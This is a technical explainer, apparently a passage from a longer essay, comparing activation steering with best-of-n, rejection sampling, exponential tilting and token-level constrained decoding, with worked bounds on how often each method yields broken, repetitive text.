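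The table also shows that lost scale can't cause all the damage. At γ = 0.7 the rest of the activation keeps 71% of its scale, and a moderate rise in temperature wouldn't multiply perplexity by 152. The remaining damage must come from the concept's direct effect on the logits, or from how later layers process an activation in such an unusual direction.

The result is also evidence against the idea that unusual length is what makes off-distribution activations harmful. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured how much activation lengths vary at each layer. On TruthfulQA answers, the standard deviation was between 1.7% and 8.0% of the average at all but the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Lengths varied more at some layers of Gemma 2 2B and GPT-OSS-20B. Aparin and Gaintseva found 11% to 16% for tokens generated by five of their models, and more for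 the other two. A 20% increase is therefore larger than the typical variation in most of these models, yet it made strong edits less damaging.

### Why would a longer activation help?

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity. Turning an activation strongly toward a concept devotes much of it to that concept, and extra length might make room for the rest of the context. They don't test this hypothesis.

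Normalisation makes the simple form of this idea hard to accept, because lengthening the whole activation scales the concept and the context equally. The next layer's normalisation undoes that scaling, so the rest of the layer receives the same vector as before.

Lengthening the residual stream reduces the influence of the layers after the edit, because their outputs then alter its direction less. Making the stream 20% longer has the same effect on the logits as keeping its length the same and dividing the output of every later layer by 1.2. The finding is therefore that, after a strong turn, the model predicts ordinary text better when the later layers' outputs are about 17% smaller. The off-distribution hypothesis would explain this if these layers respond badly to the turned activation. Reducing the output of one later layer at a time would show which of them cause the harm.

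Other comparisons give mixed results on whether restoring an activation's original length helps. *A Coin Flip Per Token* reports that doing so after adding a vector cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition to about a third. But Aparin and Gaintseva found little difference between ordinary addition and addition followed by the same correction. In both cases, the correction gives later layers more influence, which helps if they repair the text and hurts if they make it worse. Whether they repair it may depend on the model, the layer and how far the edit has turned the activation.

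Methods that preserve an activation's length can still differ in how much they harm fluency. Aparin and Gaintseva compared two such methods with the same average cosine with the steering vector. One rotated every token's activation by the same angle. The other added a fixed vector and then restored the original length, so the angle varied from token to token. At high strengths, the first method caused much higher perplexity.

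They also disturbed the rest of the activation while keeping the activation's length and its cosine with the steering vector fixed. Rotating the rest by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by a further 22%. The increase was between 32% and 43% when the rotation was along the directions in which activations normally vary most. An edit can therefore do extra damage by changing the content of the rest of the activation, even if it doesn't change its size.

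## Why does choosing among the model's own outputs keep them fluent?

Choosing among a model's own outputs keeps them fluent because selection can raise the probability of any text only by a limited factor. If the unmodified model rarely writes repetitive or incoherent text, an output chosen from a modest number of its samples will rarely be repetitive or incoherent either. This argument assumes that the unmodified model is fluent and that the score used to choose outputs does not favour the rare bad ones.

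### A limit on broken text

Suppose the unmodified model writes broken text with probability ε, and someone draws n outputs and returns one of them. The returned text can be broken only if at least one of the n outputs was broken. The chance of that is no more than the sum of the n separate chances, so

P(returned text is broken) ≤ nε

By the same reasoning, best-of-n returns any single text y with probability at most nπ(y). Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this bound to work out how much harm an inaccurate reward can do.

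If 0.1% of the model's outputs are broken (ε = 0.001) and we choose among 16 of them (n = 16), at most 1.6% of the returned texts are broken. The proof doesn't involve the reward, so this limit holds for any way of choosing among the 16 outputs, even always picking the worst one.

The real figure is usually much lower. Beirami and colleagues give the exact probabilities for best-of-n when no two texts have the same reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a fresh output scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. Then

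P(best-of-n returns y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

because all n outputs must score no higher than y, but they can't all score lower. The share of broken texts therefore depends on where they rank. For ε = 0.001 and n = 16:

| Rank of the broken texts | Share of returned texts that are broken |
|---|---|
| All at the top | 1.6% |
| Spread evenly | 0.1% |
| All in the middle | 0.00005% |
| All at the bottom | Practically 0 |

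Selecting with a reward unrelated to fluency leaves the share of broken text at 0.1%, the same as without selection. The share rises only if the reward favours broken text, and then at most 16-fold.

The limit also covers milder flaws. If a judge deducts points for clumsy prose, best-of-n multiplies the average deduction by at most n. A base model that loses 0.01 points on average would lose at most 0.16 under best-of-16.

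Edits have no such limit. In the gardener example, an intervention doubled the probability of the word "carrot". An edit that doubles the probability of every token in a 100-token loop makes the whole loop 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as likely, so a loop that the unmodified model would almost never write can become common. Best-of-16 could make the same loop at most 16 times as likely, so it would still be very rare.

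Choosing among outputs does not ensure fluency if the base model often produces broken text. With ε = 0.1, the limit for n = 16 is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, and choosing by a reward unrelated to fluency would still return broken text 10% of the time.

### Why rare goals weaken the limit

For rejection sampling, let p be the acceptance rate, the probability that an output from the base model passes the test. After rejection, a text y has probability π(y)/p if it passes and 0 if it fails. The share of broken text is therefore at most ε/p.

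If a model's output passes a test with probability p, keeping only the outputs that pass makes each of them 1/p times as likely. The KL divergence from the original model is therefore exactly ln(1/p), as Beirami and colleagues show. If the test is partly random, ln(1/p) is an upper limit.

If 0.1% of the model's texts are broken (ε = 0.001) and 1% of all its texts pass the test (p = 0.01), up to 10% of the accepted texts could be broken. The share reaches 10% only if every broken text passes. If broken texts pass as often as other texts, it stays at 0.1%. The KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats, in both cases.

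At p = 0.001 the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. When outputs that meet the goal are as rare as broken text, fluency depends on whether the test can tell them apart. A simple check for the word "carrot", for instance, would accept a story that repeats the word a hundred times.

Best-of-n has the same problem, because rare goals require a large n. If only 1% of outputs meet the goal, we need n = 299 for a 95% chance that at least one does. If a fraction ε = 0.001 of outputs are broken, the chance that those 299 include a broken one is about 26%, and best-of-n would always return it if the score ranked broken outputs highest.

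One remedy is to change the prompt before selecting. Asking for carrots, for example, may make carrot stories much more common. If that raised p from 1% to 50% and left ε at 0.1%, the upper limit on broken text would fall from 10% to 0.2%.

Another remedy, which Sriraman and Block propose, is to draw N outputs, rank them by reward and return a random one from the top N/M. No text then becomes more than M times as likely as it was under the original model, however large N is. For example, if someone draws 1,600 outputs and picks at random from the best 100, at most 1.6% of the returned texts will be broken, compared with up to 80% if they always take the single best.

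### The exponential tilt

Best-of-n and rejection sampling both gain reward by moving away from the base distribution. To find the best possible trade, we can look for the distribution q that maximises

J(q) = (average reward under q) − KL(q‖π)/β

The number β sets how much the reward counts compared with the KL penalty. The answer is the exponential tilt:

q*(y) = π(y) exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the reward of y, and Z is the sum of π(y) exp(βr(y)) over all possible texts, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

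To prove this, note that the logarithm of q*(y)/π(y) is βr(y) − ln Z. It follows from the definition of KL divergence that, for any q,

KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖π) − β × (average reward under q) + ln Z

and rearranging gives

J(q) = ( ln Z − KL(q‖q*) ) / β

Z doesn't depend on q. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J is highest only at q = q*. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) state the same result in *How to post-train on a surrogate* and note that it also describes the ideal outcome of the standard methods for fine-tuning a model on human preferences.

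For example, suppose one story in fifty has a carrot, and the reward is 1 for a carrot and 0 otherwise. Setting β = 4 multiplies the odds of a carrot by e⁴, or about 55, so 53% of the stories now have one.

The tilt changes the relative probability of two texts y and y′ only through the difference in their rewards:

q*(y)/q*(y′) = π(y)/π(y′) × exp( β(r(y) − r(y′)) )

If two texts earn the same reward, the tilt leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. Suppose the reward depends only on whether a story contains a carrot, and the base model is a million times more likely to write a well-formed carrot story than a garbled version of it. Both earn a reward of 1, so the well-formed story is still a million times more likely after the tilt. Rejection sampling with a fixed test also preserves these ratios among the texts it accepts.

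Taimeskhanov and colleagues' simplified model of steering also led to an exponential tilt, but it reweighted individual tokens by a factor that was the same in every sentence. When choosing among outputs, the weight depends on the whole text. Once a story mentions a carrot, mentioning another doesn't increase the story's weight, so the tilt doesn't favor stories that repeat the word.

### What the KL penalty does not protect

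The KL penalty rules out any text the base model could never write. For other texts, it limits only an average, which can stay fairly small even when a rare kind of text becomes common.

Dandapanthula and colleagues show this with a simple model that has good outputs, which all score 0, and bad outputs, which have a total probability of ε but mistakenly score γ. After the tilt, the share of bad outputs is

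ε exp(βγ) / (1 − ε + ε exp(βγ))

With ε = 0.001 and γ = 1, this share is 5% at β = 4, 50% at β = 6.9 and 96% at β = 10. When half the outputs are bad, the KL divergence is 2.8 nats, less than the 4.6 nats in the rejection sampling example, where at most 10% of the texts could be broken. A lower KL divergence can therefore come with more broken text.

If the rewards lie between 0 and R, the tilt can make a text up to exp(βR) times as likely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, point out that the number of draws needed to sample the tilt by rejection can therefore grow exponentially too. They replace the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which is based on the square of q/π and so discourages large ratios much more strongly. The best weights then rise linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and no text becomes more than 1 + βR times as likely.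 For β = 10 and R = 1, the limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 for the tilt.

### How far does best-of-n move the distribution?

Many papers have given the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base distribution as

ln n − (n − 1)/n

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is only an upper limit. It can be derived by arranging all possible outputs along a line from 0 to 1 in order of increasing reward, giving each a segment as long as its probability. Drawing an output from the base model is then like picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n is like picking n random points and keeping the one furthest to the right.

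That point lies to the left of v only if all n points do, which has probability vⁿ. Its density at v is therefore nvⁿ⁻¹, whereas a single random point has density 1 everywhere. The KL divergence between the two is

∫₀¹ nvⁿ⁻¹ ln(nvⁿ⁻¹) dv = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This calculation uses the point's exact position, but best-of-n returns only an output, and every point on a segment gives the same output. Merging points in this way can lower the KL divergence but can't raise it, so the true divergence is at most the value the formula gives.

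Beirami and colleagues' example has two equally likely outputs, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 1. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the better output becomes almost certain, but that only doubles its probability. The KL divergence can therefore never exceed ln 2, or 0.693 nats, while the formula keeps growing:

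| n | Formula | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.459 |
| 16 | 1.835 | 0.693 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 |

The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to repeat an output. If no output has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For stories with probabilities below one in a million, this is less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. In Beirami and colleagues' test on Gemma 9B, the formula gave a value that was clearly too high even at n of about 20 for a question such as "What is the capital of France?", where the model keeps giving the same few answers. Studies that used the formula have therefore sometimes overstated how far best-of-n moves from the base model.

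Even where the formula is accurate, the KL divergence grows slowly with n, reaching 3.6 nats at n = 100 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. In the gardener example, a shift of 0.109 nats at each of 100 tokens added up to 10.9 nats. Best-of-n would need about 150,000 outputs to move the distribution that far. Resampled text stays fluent partly because resampling usually moves the distribution less than a strong edit does.

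KL divergence is also a weaker guarantee of fluency than the limit nε. If we knew only that a method had moved 1.84 nats from a base model with ε = 0.001, as many as 36% of its texts could be broken. If we also knew that the method was best-of-16, the maximum would be 1.6%.

### Why best-of-n comes close to the best trade-off

The optimal reward–KL curve shows the highest average reward that any method can reach at each KL divergence. The exponential tilts with different values of β trace this curve. Best-of-n often comes close to it, though it isn't designed to follow it.

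The line from 0 to 1 shows why. Position v is the percentile of an output when we rank outputs by reward. If every output has a tiny probability, best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at percentile v by

nvⁿ⁻¹ = n exp( (n − 1) ln v )

This is an exponential tilt with β = n − 1 and the logarithm of the percentile, ln v, as the reward, so best-of-n is exactly optimal for that reward. For other rewards it isn't exactly optimal, but like the tilt, it still gives more weight to higher-ranked outputs.

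Suppose instead that the reward is the percentile itself. Its average is then the win rate, the probability that the returned text scores higher than a fresh output from the base model. For best-of-n this is n/(n + 1), because the fresh output is the highest scorer among n + 1 outputs with probability 1/(n + 1). We can compare the KL divergence of best-of-n with that of a tilt that has the same win rate:

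| n | Win rate | KL, best-of-n | KL, tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.636 | 0.617 |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.835 | 1.833 |

By n = 16 the difference between best-of-n and the tilt is negligible. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) provides some experimental support for this similarity. Its experiments used reward models trained on different numbers of comparisons between texts. The true reward rose with the square root of the logarithm of that number, both for best-of-n and for a sampled version of the tilt.

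Rejection sampling with a fixed threshold does worse on KL divergence. To reach a win rate of 94.1%, it must accept only the top 11.8% of outputs, which gives a divergence of 2.14 nats. But it needs only 8.5 outputs on average, and it makes no text more than 8.5 times as likely, compared with 16 times for best-of-16. With ε = 0.001, at most 0.85% of its outputs can be broken text, instead of 1.6%. The best method by KL divergence is therefore not the best for guaranteeing fluency. Sriraman and Block prove that keeping only the top 1/M of outputs is optimal when the penalty applies only to the part of a text's new probability that exceeds M times its original probability.

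Best-of-n can also be far from the optimal curve when there are few possible outputs and their rewards are very unequal. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three:

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Probability under best-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.016 | 0.24 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.164 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.820 | 0.23 |

Best-of-5 has an average reward of 0.277 and a KL divergence of 0.60 nats. A tilt can reach the same average reward with 0.31 nats. Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so it moves a lot of probability to B, which ranks above A but has only a slightly higher reward. In this example, best-of-n comes close to the optimal curve only when n is about 50.

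Beirami and colleagues also tested a model with three outputs and found best-of-n close to optimal. They measured win rate, which depends only on the order of the rewards, so the two results don't conflict. How good best-of-n looks depends partly on whether the size of a reward matters beyond its rank.

### Soft best-of-n

Sampling directly from the exponential tilt is impractical, because computing Z would mean scoring every text the model could write. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proposes an approximation that needs only n outputs. The software draws n outputs from the base model and scores them, as in best-of-n. But instead of always returning the highest scorer, it returns output i with probability

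exp(βrᵢ) / Σ exp(βrⱼ), summed over the n outputs

At β = 0, every output is equally likely to be chosen, which gives the base distribution. As β increases, the method chooses the highest-scoring output more often and approaches best-of-n. For values of β in between, the method approaches the exponential tilt as n grows, because the sum in the denominator, divided by n, estimates Z more accurately with more outputs.

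The paper also proves how fast the approximation improves. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, and qₙ is the distribution that soft best-of-n produces, then

KL(q*‖qₙ) ≤ sinh²(β/2) / n

where sinh x = (eˣ − e⁻ˣ)/2. This is O(1/n) convergence, which means that doubling n halves the limit on the error. A matching lower limit shows that no faster rate is possible in general.

The number of outputs needed depends heavily on β. At β = 4, the limit on the error is 0.13 nats for n = 100 and 0.013 nats for n = 1,000. At β = 10, it is 55 nats for n = 100, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. To keep the error below 0.1 nats with 100 outputs, β can be at most 3.7. A strong tilt needs more outputs because it puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring texts, and n outputs can't represent that distribution unless they include some of those texts.

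In the example with three outputs, soft best-of-n can stay close to the optimal curve even at small n because it accounts for how much better C is than B, but users have to choose both n and β. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) offers a method with only one setting. It generates a random number of outputs (one plus a number from a Poisson distribution) and returns the highest scorer. If the rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average reward. For ordinary best-of-2, the difference was 0.02 nats.

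Soft best-of-n also limits broken text in two ways. It returns one of n outputs, so the limit nε still applies. And with rewards between 0 and 1, it can't make any text more than e^β times as likely as it is under the model, however large n is. At β = 4 and ε = 0.001, at most 5.5% of the returned texts are broken, even with 1,000 outputs to choose from. Ordinary best-of-1,000 could return broken text up to 63% of the time if broken text scored highest.

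## Does controlling each token keep the guarantee?

Controlling each token can keep the guarantee, but only if the software weighs each candidate token by how the rest of the text is likely to turn out. Best-of-16 chooses once among 16 finished texts, so it can make a text at most 16 times as likely. Token-level control changes the probabilities hundreds of times in one text, and these changes multiply. With the right weights, most of them cancel, so the combined effect stays limited. The simplest last-layer edit instead adds a fixed bonus to the same tokens at every step, so its combined effect has no such limit.

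### Weighing a token by what may follow it

The exponential tilt multiplies the probability of a finished text y by exp(βr(y)) and then normalises. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, set out a known way to sample from it one token at a time. Let ψ(s) be the average of exp(βr(y)) over all the ways in which the unmodified model might finish the partial text s. The software then picks the next token z with probability

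q*(z | s) = π(z | s) × ψ(sz) / ψ(s)

where sz is the text s with z added. When we multiply these probabilities over a whole text, each ψ in a numerator cancels the same ψ in the next denominator. Only the last numerator, exp(βr(y)), and the first denominator, Z, remain, so the result is exactly the tilt.

Suppose again that 2% of the model's stories contain a carrot, that the reward is 1 for a carrot and 0 otherwise, and that β = 4. If a partial story has probability c of containing a carrot when finished, then its ψ is 1 + 53.6c.

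| Text so far | Chance of a carrot | ψ | Factor since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2% | 2.07 | |
| "The gardener" | 10% | 6.36 | 3.1 |
| "The gardener dug up a carrot" | 100% | 54.6 | 8.6 |
| Any continuation of that | 100% | 54.6 | 1 |

The factors multiply to about 26, so every carrot story becomes about 26 times as likely, however long it is and however many carrots it mentions. Once the first carrot has appeared, every later factor is 1 and the model writes as it normally would. In the terms of *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), the logarithms of the factors have a sum that depends only on the reward of the finished text.

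Nobody can compute ψ exactly for a real model, because it is an average over every possible continuation. Practical methods have to estimate it or replace it with something simpler.

### Scoring by expected reward

Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding, from 2023, uses the expected reward V(s), which is the average reward of the texts that the unmodified model would write from s. The software chooses the next token with probability proportional to

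π(z | s) exp(λV(sz))

where λ sets the strength of the control. They proved that this is the best choice for an objective at a single token: λ times the gain in expected reward, minus the KL divergence of the next-token probabilities.

Mudgal and colleagues' objective does not produce the exponential tilt, because it values each token as if the unmodified model would write everything after it, when in fact the software will go on controlling the later tokens. The difference doesn't come from measuring KL divergence token by token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) notes that penalising the divergence at every token is equivalent to penalising it over the whole text.

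Suppose one opening always leads to a reward of 0.5, while another leads to 0 or 1 with equal probability. Both have an expected reward of 0.5, so they get the same score from the expected-reward scorer. But controlling later tokens can make the second opening lead to a reward of 1 more often than not. At β = 4, the exact weight ψ is 7.4 for the first opening and 27.8 for the second.

In the carrot example with λ = 4, the expected-reward scorer favors the gardener opening less than the exact method does, and later favors the word "carrot" more. It gives the gardener opening 1.4 times the weight of an opening that leaves the chance of a carrot at 2%, while the exact factor is 3.1. When the word "carrot" becomes possible, the scorer gives it 37 times the weight of a word that leaves the chance at 10%, compared with 8.6 times for the exact method.

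Even so, an exact expected-reward scorer limits how much text can be broken. V(s) is the average of V(sz) over the next tokens, and the exponential curve bends upwards, so the average of exp(λV(sz)) is at least exp(λV(s)). Each token's factor is therefore at most exp(λ(V(sz) − V(s))). When these limits are multiplied over a whole text, the intermediate values cancel as before, so no text becomes more than exp(λ(r(y) − average reward)) times as likely. With rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 4 and ε = 0.001, at most 5.5% of texts are broken.

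A learned scorer has no such guarantee, because its errors may not cancel out. If it overrates the next token of a loop by 0.02 compared with the alternatives, that token becomes up to 8% more likely at λ = 4. The same error at each of 100 tokens could make the loop about 3,000 times as likely.

Errors are especially likely on partial texts unlike those in the scorer's training data. Mudgal and colleagues train their scorer on ordinary outputs but then use it on texts it has helped to shape. Zhou and colleagues therefore train theirs on texts generated with control at first and without it after that, and repeat this as the scorer improves. They also estimate the exact weight ψ instead of the expected reward. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, their method was more accurate than controlled decoding and had a lower KL divergence. On a path-finding puzzle the two methods did about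 equally well, so the theoretical difference doesn't always matter in practice.

### Choosing tokens or blocks

The blockwise version of controlled decoding chooses among K short continuations sampled from the unmodified model, rather than reweighting tokens. When the block is as long as the whole text, this is best-of-n.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the two versions with best-of-n and several fine-tuning methods, using a small PaLM 2 model. They plotted either each method's reward or how often its output beat the base model's against its KL divergence, up to about 10 nats.

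| Goal | Token by token | Block by block | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | Better than fine-tuning | As good as best-of-n | Joint best |
| Helpful, harmless replies | Little improvement | Large improvement | Best |
| Better summaries | Not reported | Better than fine-tuning | Best |

When the reward was reply length, the blockwise version with K = 6 reached about the same length and KL divergence as best-of-50. But length is easy to predict from a partial text. For helpfulness and summaries, where a larger PaLM 2 model judged the outputs, choosing among finished texts gave the best trade-off. Shorter blocks generally did worse than longer ones, up to the maximum of 32 tokens.

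Noise in the scorer probably explains much of this. Given pairs of finished replies, the scorer picked the one people preferred only 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model it had learned from. Partial replies should be harder to judge, and shorter blocks require more of these uncertain decisions. The comparison may also understate how well best-of-n and the blockwise version did, because the researchers used upper limits for their KL divergence.

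Choosing a text block by block takes fewer samples than choosing among whole texts, but it weakens the guarantee. Each choice among six candidate blocks can make a text up to 6 times as likely as it was under the unmodified model, so four choices can make it up to 6⁴ = 1,296 times as likely. Picking the best of 50 whole texts can make it at most 50 times as likely. The risk from choosing by block is still small if the unmodified model rarely breaks down when it continues unbroken text. For example, if its chance of breaking down in the next block is at most 0.1% after any unbroken beginning, the risk is at most 0.6% for each choice and 2.4% for the whole text.

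Mudgal and colleagues used KL divergence as a stand-in for damage and did not measure fluency, so their curves don't show how fluent the token-by-token outputs are.

### How a local filter distorts the text

The most common form of token-level control is a filter that blocks any token that would break a rule, such as the grammar of a programming language. This guarantees that the output follows the rule, but it can badly distort the distribution of outputs.

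Suppose the first word of a text is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The unmodified model meets the goal 1% of the time after A and 50% of the time after B. The goal depends on the second word, so a filter doesn't block either choice of first word.

| Outcome | Unmodified model | Correct conditioning | Filter at the second word |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, goal met | 0.9% | 15% | 90% |
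| B, goal met | 5.0% | 85% | 10% |
| Goal not met | 94.1% | 0% | 0% |

Rejection sampling gives the correct column. Of every 1,000 texts, 59 meet the goal, and 50 of those start with B. Rejection sampling makes each of the 59 texts 17 times as likely. The filter leaves A at 90% and then forces a continuation that the model would produce only 1% of the time. This makes those texts 100 times as likely, but the better texts, which start with B, only twice as likely. Both methods always meet the goal, but the KL divergence is 4.2 nats for the filter and 2.8 for rejection sampling.

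*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which no word may have more than five letters. The model has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg". Every step so far has obeyed the rule, but the sentence now has no natural continuation that also obeys it.

A filter can also leave the text unfinished. A model writing JSON, a format for structured data, can keep opening brackets forever without breaking a rule. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* that the output is then invalid when the software reaches its token limit.

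In principle, the weight ψ fixes this. For a test that a text either passes or fails, ψ is the probability that the unmodified model will go on to produce a text that passes. Multiplying A's probability of 0.9 by 0.01 and B's probability of 0.1 by 0.5 gives 0.009 and 0.05, or 15% and 85% after normalising.

Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, estimate this probability with a small model. They draw 1,000 unfiltered outputs for each grammar, record which are valid, and train the small model on them to predict whether the output will be valid from the candidate token and the current position in the grammar. On 14 grammars for logical expressions, the correction cut the KL divergence from the correct distribution to between a quarter and a fifth of the filter's on average. It added little or no time. The results on database queries were less consistent, and the plain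 filter did best on one of the four. The researchers measured divergence only over valid outputs that appeared in their samples, so rare valid outputs hardly counted.

### A constant edit pays a constant bonus

An edit just before the output layer also reweights tokens. There the logits are Wh, where h is the final activation and W is the output matrix, as in the standard design that *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes. Adding a vector u changes them to

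W(h + u) = Wh + Wu

Because softmax is exponential, the added part becomes a factor. The new probability of token z is

π(z | s) exp((Wu)_z) / Σ π(y | s) exp((Wu)_y), summed over all tokens y

where (Wu)_z is the entry of Wu for token z. The edit multiplies each token's probability by exp((Wu)_z) and then normalises. This holds exactly for any model that computes its logits in this way, without the simplifying assumptions that Taimeskhanov and colleagues needed for their version.

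The exact method also multiplies probabilities by a factor, but its factor depends on the text so far. If u is constant, "carrot" gets the same bonus in the first sentence, in the middle of a verb phrase, and after the word has already appeared twenty times.

Suppose the bonus is 6 for "carrot" and 0 for everything else, so the factor is 403. Where the unmodified model gives "carrot" a probability of 0.1%, the edited model gives it 29%. Once the story has a carrot, the exact factor would be 1, but the edit still applies 403. If a few carrots have raised the unmodified probability of another one to 5%, the edit raises it to 95%.

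Over a whole text, these bonuses multiply to exp(6 × the number of carrot mentions). The edit therefore rewards each mention of a carrot, although the goal was a story with a carrot in it. This can explain why edited models repeat words related to the concept.

It also fits with the loops often keeping some grammar. After "Carrots", the unmodified model might give "carrot" a probability of one in a million. Multiplying that by 403 only raises it to 0.04%, so the model writes "are" first and repeats itself at the next opportunity.

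Most steering happens at earlier layers, where this formula doesn't apply. The later layers process the edited activation with non-linear functions, and normalisation rescales it, so the same u changes the logits differently in different sentences. Attention also feeds the edited activations into the computation for later tokens, whereas a last-layer edit affects later tokens only by changing which tokens are sampled.

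Dividing the edited probabilities by the original ones still gives a factor for each token, but we can't calculate those factors from Wu alone. Their dependence on context may help, for example if later layers weaken the push where the grammar requires a verb, but it may also do harm if those layers respond badly to an unusual activation. The constant-bonus explanation is therefore exact for the last layer and only suggestive for the middle layers.

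To reproduce the exact weights, a last-layer edit would have to change with the text so that (Wu)_z equalled ln ψ(sz) plus a constant for every token z. This may be impossible, because u has a few thousand numbers and the vocabulary may have over 100,000 tokens. Some methods optimise the edit for each context, which at least avoids the problem of a constant bonus. But Özgü and colleagues note that the ideal correction needs only the output probabilities and no change to the model's internal states.

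### Correcting the distortion with several drafts

Sequential Monte Carlo offers a way to correct local distortion without knowing ψ exactly. The software writes several drafts at once, which researchers call particles, and repeats three steps:

1. It extends each draft by a token or a block, often using a filter.
2. It multiplies the draft's weight by a correction.
3. It redraws the set of drafts at random in proportion to their weights, so that strong drafts are copied and weak ones disappear.

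*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the weight as correcting for the difference between the distribution the draft came from and the intended one. With a simple filter, the correction at each step is the total probability the unmodified model assigned to the permitted tokens.

In the example with A and B, 100 drafts would include about 90 that start with A and 10 that start with B. The filter then forces the second word. Each A draft gets a weight of 0.01, because only 1% of the model's probability was on permitted words, and each B draft gets 0.5. The A drafts total 0.9 and the B drafts total 5, so B has about 85% of the weight, which is the correct share.

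With only 10 drafts, there is a 35% chance that none starts with B, and weighting the drafts cannot then produce one that does. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) note in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that the number of drafts needed grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the intended distribution and the one the drafts are sampled from.

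Better predictions reduce the number of drafts needed. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, train a network to estimate ψ and use it to choose tokens and weight the drafts. If the estimates are poor, the method needs more drafts, but the target stays the same because the last step still uses the true score. In controlled decoding, an error in the scorer changes the target.

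### How much does the correction help?

Loula and colleagues measured each part of the method separately, using 10 drafts. On a set of database questions, a grammar filter alone gave the right result 55.9% of the time, and correcting the weights raised this to 59.7%. The correction also raised the average quality score of generated drug-like molecules from 0.189 to 0.228. It made no difference when the task was to state a planning goal in formal language.

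The larger gains came from adding tests that are too slow to run on every possible token, such as simulating a plan, and from redrawing the drafts as they were being written. Together, these raised the score for planning goals from 0.086 to 0.419 and the score for molecules to 0.577. Loula and colleagues suggest that local distortion may be milder in these tasks than in ordinary prose.

Filtering is slow when it checks every token in a large vocabulary. Lipkin and colleagues' software instead draws one token and tests it. If the token fails, the software removes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as checking every token, and on a pattern-matching task it was about 50 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

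But the correction needs the total probability of the permitted tokens, which the software no longer knows. To estimate it, the software goes on drawing until it has accepted a token twice, and calculates

(1 − probability of the tokens rejected before the first acceptance) / (1 + total number of rejections)

Suppose there are only two tokens, a permitted one with probability 0.2 and a forbidden one with probability 0.8. The estimate is 1 if the software never draws the forbidden token (probability 0.04), 0.5 if it draws that token after the first acceptance (0.16), and 0.1 if it draws that token first (0.8). The average estimate is 0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.2, which matches the permitted token's probability. Single estimates can be far off, but sequential Monte Carlo only requires the average to be correct.

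They compared this method with an uncorrected filter and with testing finished texts, which is a form of rejection sampling with a fixed number of draws:

| Task | Filter, no correction | Finished texts, 10 draws | Corrected filter, 5 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | 0.569 | 0.600 | 0.608 |
| JSON documents | 0.781 | 0.845 | 0.903 |
| Planning goals | 0.180 | 0.205 | 0.528 |
| Molecules | 0.568 | 0.539 | 0.568 |
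| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.781 | 0.990 |

Correction helped on the first three tasks. On the other two, the filter allowed a token only if some valid ending remained, so it already avoided dead ends. For database queries, testing finished texts did almost as well as the corrected filter and took about half as long. For planning goals, where the unmodified model succeeded only 3% of the time, ten finished texts were rarely enough. Controlling each token is therefore most useful when success is rare, which is also when resampling places the weakest limits on broken text.

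Dang and colleagues made the filter look further ahead in two ways. One version forbids any token that would leave too little room to finish. On function calls in JSON, all its outputs were valid, compared with 95% for an ordinary filter with four drafts. Another version adds a small statistical model that estimates how likely a valid ending is. With eight drafts, it answered 69.1% of database questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the ordinary filter. With a single draft, which leaves nothing to reweight, it answered only 56.2% correctly, compared with 59.8%. It also made generation three to ten times slower, depending on the size of the statistical model.

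They also tested the method on short sentences that had to include given words, such as "car", "snow" and "drive". The corrected sentences were closer to ones people had written. Of these tests, this one is most like the carrot story, though similarity to human sentences is only a rough measure of fluency. The other tasks have strict answers, and whether a query is correct doesn't measure the quality of prose.

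Distortion can occur without a filter or left-to-right writing. *Twist, Don't Tilt* (2026) proves that it also occurs in masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps. Even when each step follows the rule's probabilities exactly, the finished texts can still have the wrong distribution.

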